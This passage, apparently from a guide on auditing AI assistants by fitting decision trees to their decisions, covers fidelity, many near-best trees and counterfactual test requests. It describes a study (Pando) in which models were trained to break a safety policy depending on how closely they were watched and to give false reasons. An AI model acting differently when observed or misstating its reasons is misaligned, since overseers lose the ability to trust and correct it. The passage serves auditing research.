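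A tree can also become outdated when the prompt or the model changes. Yao and colleagues added a sentence telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide, which cut the effect of the past decisions from 39 to 22 points. Changing the model made an even larger difference. The effect was 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the researchers detected none for the larger Claude Opus 5.5. If a company replaced Haiku with Opus, a tree with a question about past decisions would no longer describe its assistant accurately. The company should therefore keep a fixed set of test requests, including the altered ones, and rerun it after every change to the prompt or the model.

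The same applies when a tree takes over part of a language model's work, as in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*. Once the tree handles some kinds of report, someone should still send a sample of those reports to the language model to check whether it would now answer differently.

### Why equally good trees can tell different stories

Even if a tree passes these tests, many other trees may do about as well. McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, listed every tree with at most three questions in a row whose score was within 0.01 of the best. The score is the share of errors plus a penalty for each end point. They then merged trees that make the same decision in every possible case. The table shows averages over five splits of each data set.

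| Data set | Near-best trees | Different rules among them |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 641 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 436 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,267 |
| FICO (credit) | 8,086 | 752 |

These trees predict outcomes, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* points out that the same methods can distill a policy if its decisions replace the outcomes. We should therefore expect that, as with outcomes, many different trees will fit a language model's decisions almost as well as the best one.

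Suppose two trees each match 960 of the purchasing assistant's 1,000 decisions. One checks whether the request is for more than 10,000 euros, and the other checks whether it needs a director's signature. The first suggests that the assistant is careful with money, and the second that it avoids paperwork. Expensive requests nearly always need a signature, so the two checks give the same result for 980 requests. If each tree matches the assistant on about half of the other 20, we can't use fidelity to choose between them. A manager who saw only one of the trees would probably accept its explanation.

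To settle the matter, an auditor could invent cheap requests that need a signature and expensive ones that don't, and see what the assistant does. This is quicker than using more requests of the usual kind, which might never settle it. McTavish and colleagues' algorithm could help. It compares two trees and either shows that they always agree or finds a case on which they differ, which the auditor could then give to the assistant. Some of these cases may be impossible in practice. In the breast cancer data, for example, two trees might differ only for a cell nucleus with a large area and a small perimeter.

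Asking the language model for its reasons is a less dependable way to choose between trees. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to follow hidden decision trees one to four questions deep. In one scenario, the model decides whether to break a safety policy, and the hidden rule might depend on how closely anyone is watching. The researchers trained some models to give the true reason, some to give none and some to give a false reason based on unrelated facts. Another language model then saw ten decisions and tried to work out the rule.

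When the stated reasons were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any method for looking inside the network. When they were false or missing, the most useful internal methods, which estimate how strongly each fact affects the answer, improved predictions by only three to five percentage points. Ten decisions are very few for this task, because a complete tree with four questions on every path has 16 end points, and at least six of them never appear among the ten cases. An auditor who can choose the cases and ask for thousands of them has a much easier task.

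Two language models can also make the same decisions for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the use of open models as stand-ins for closed ones, and finds that an open model can predict a closed model's answers without giving the same weight to the same parts of the input. No set of cases can distinguish two trees that always make the same decision, such as those of the two soldiers who checked the warning signs in different orders.
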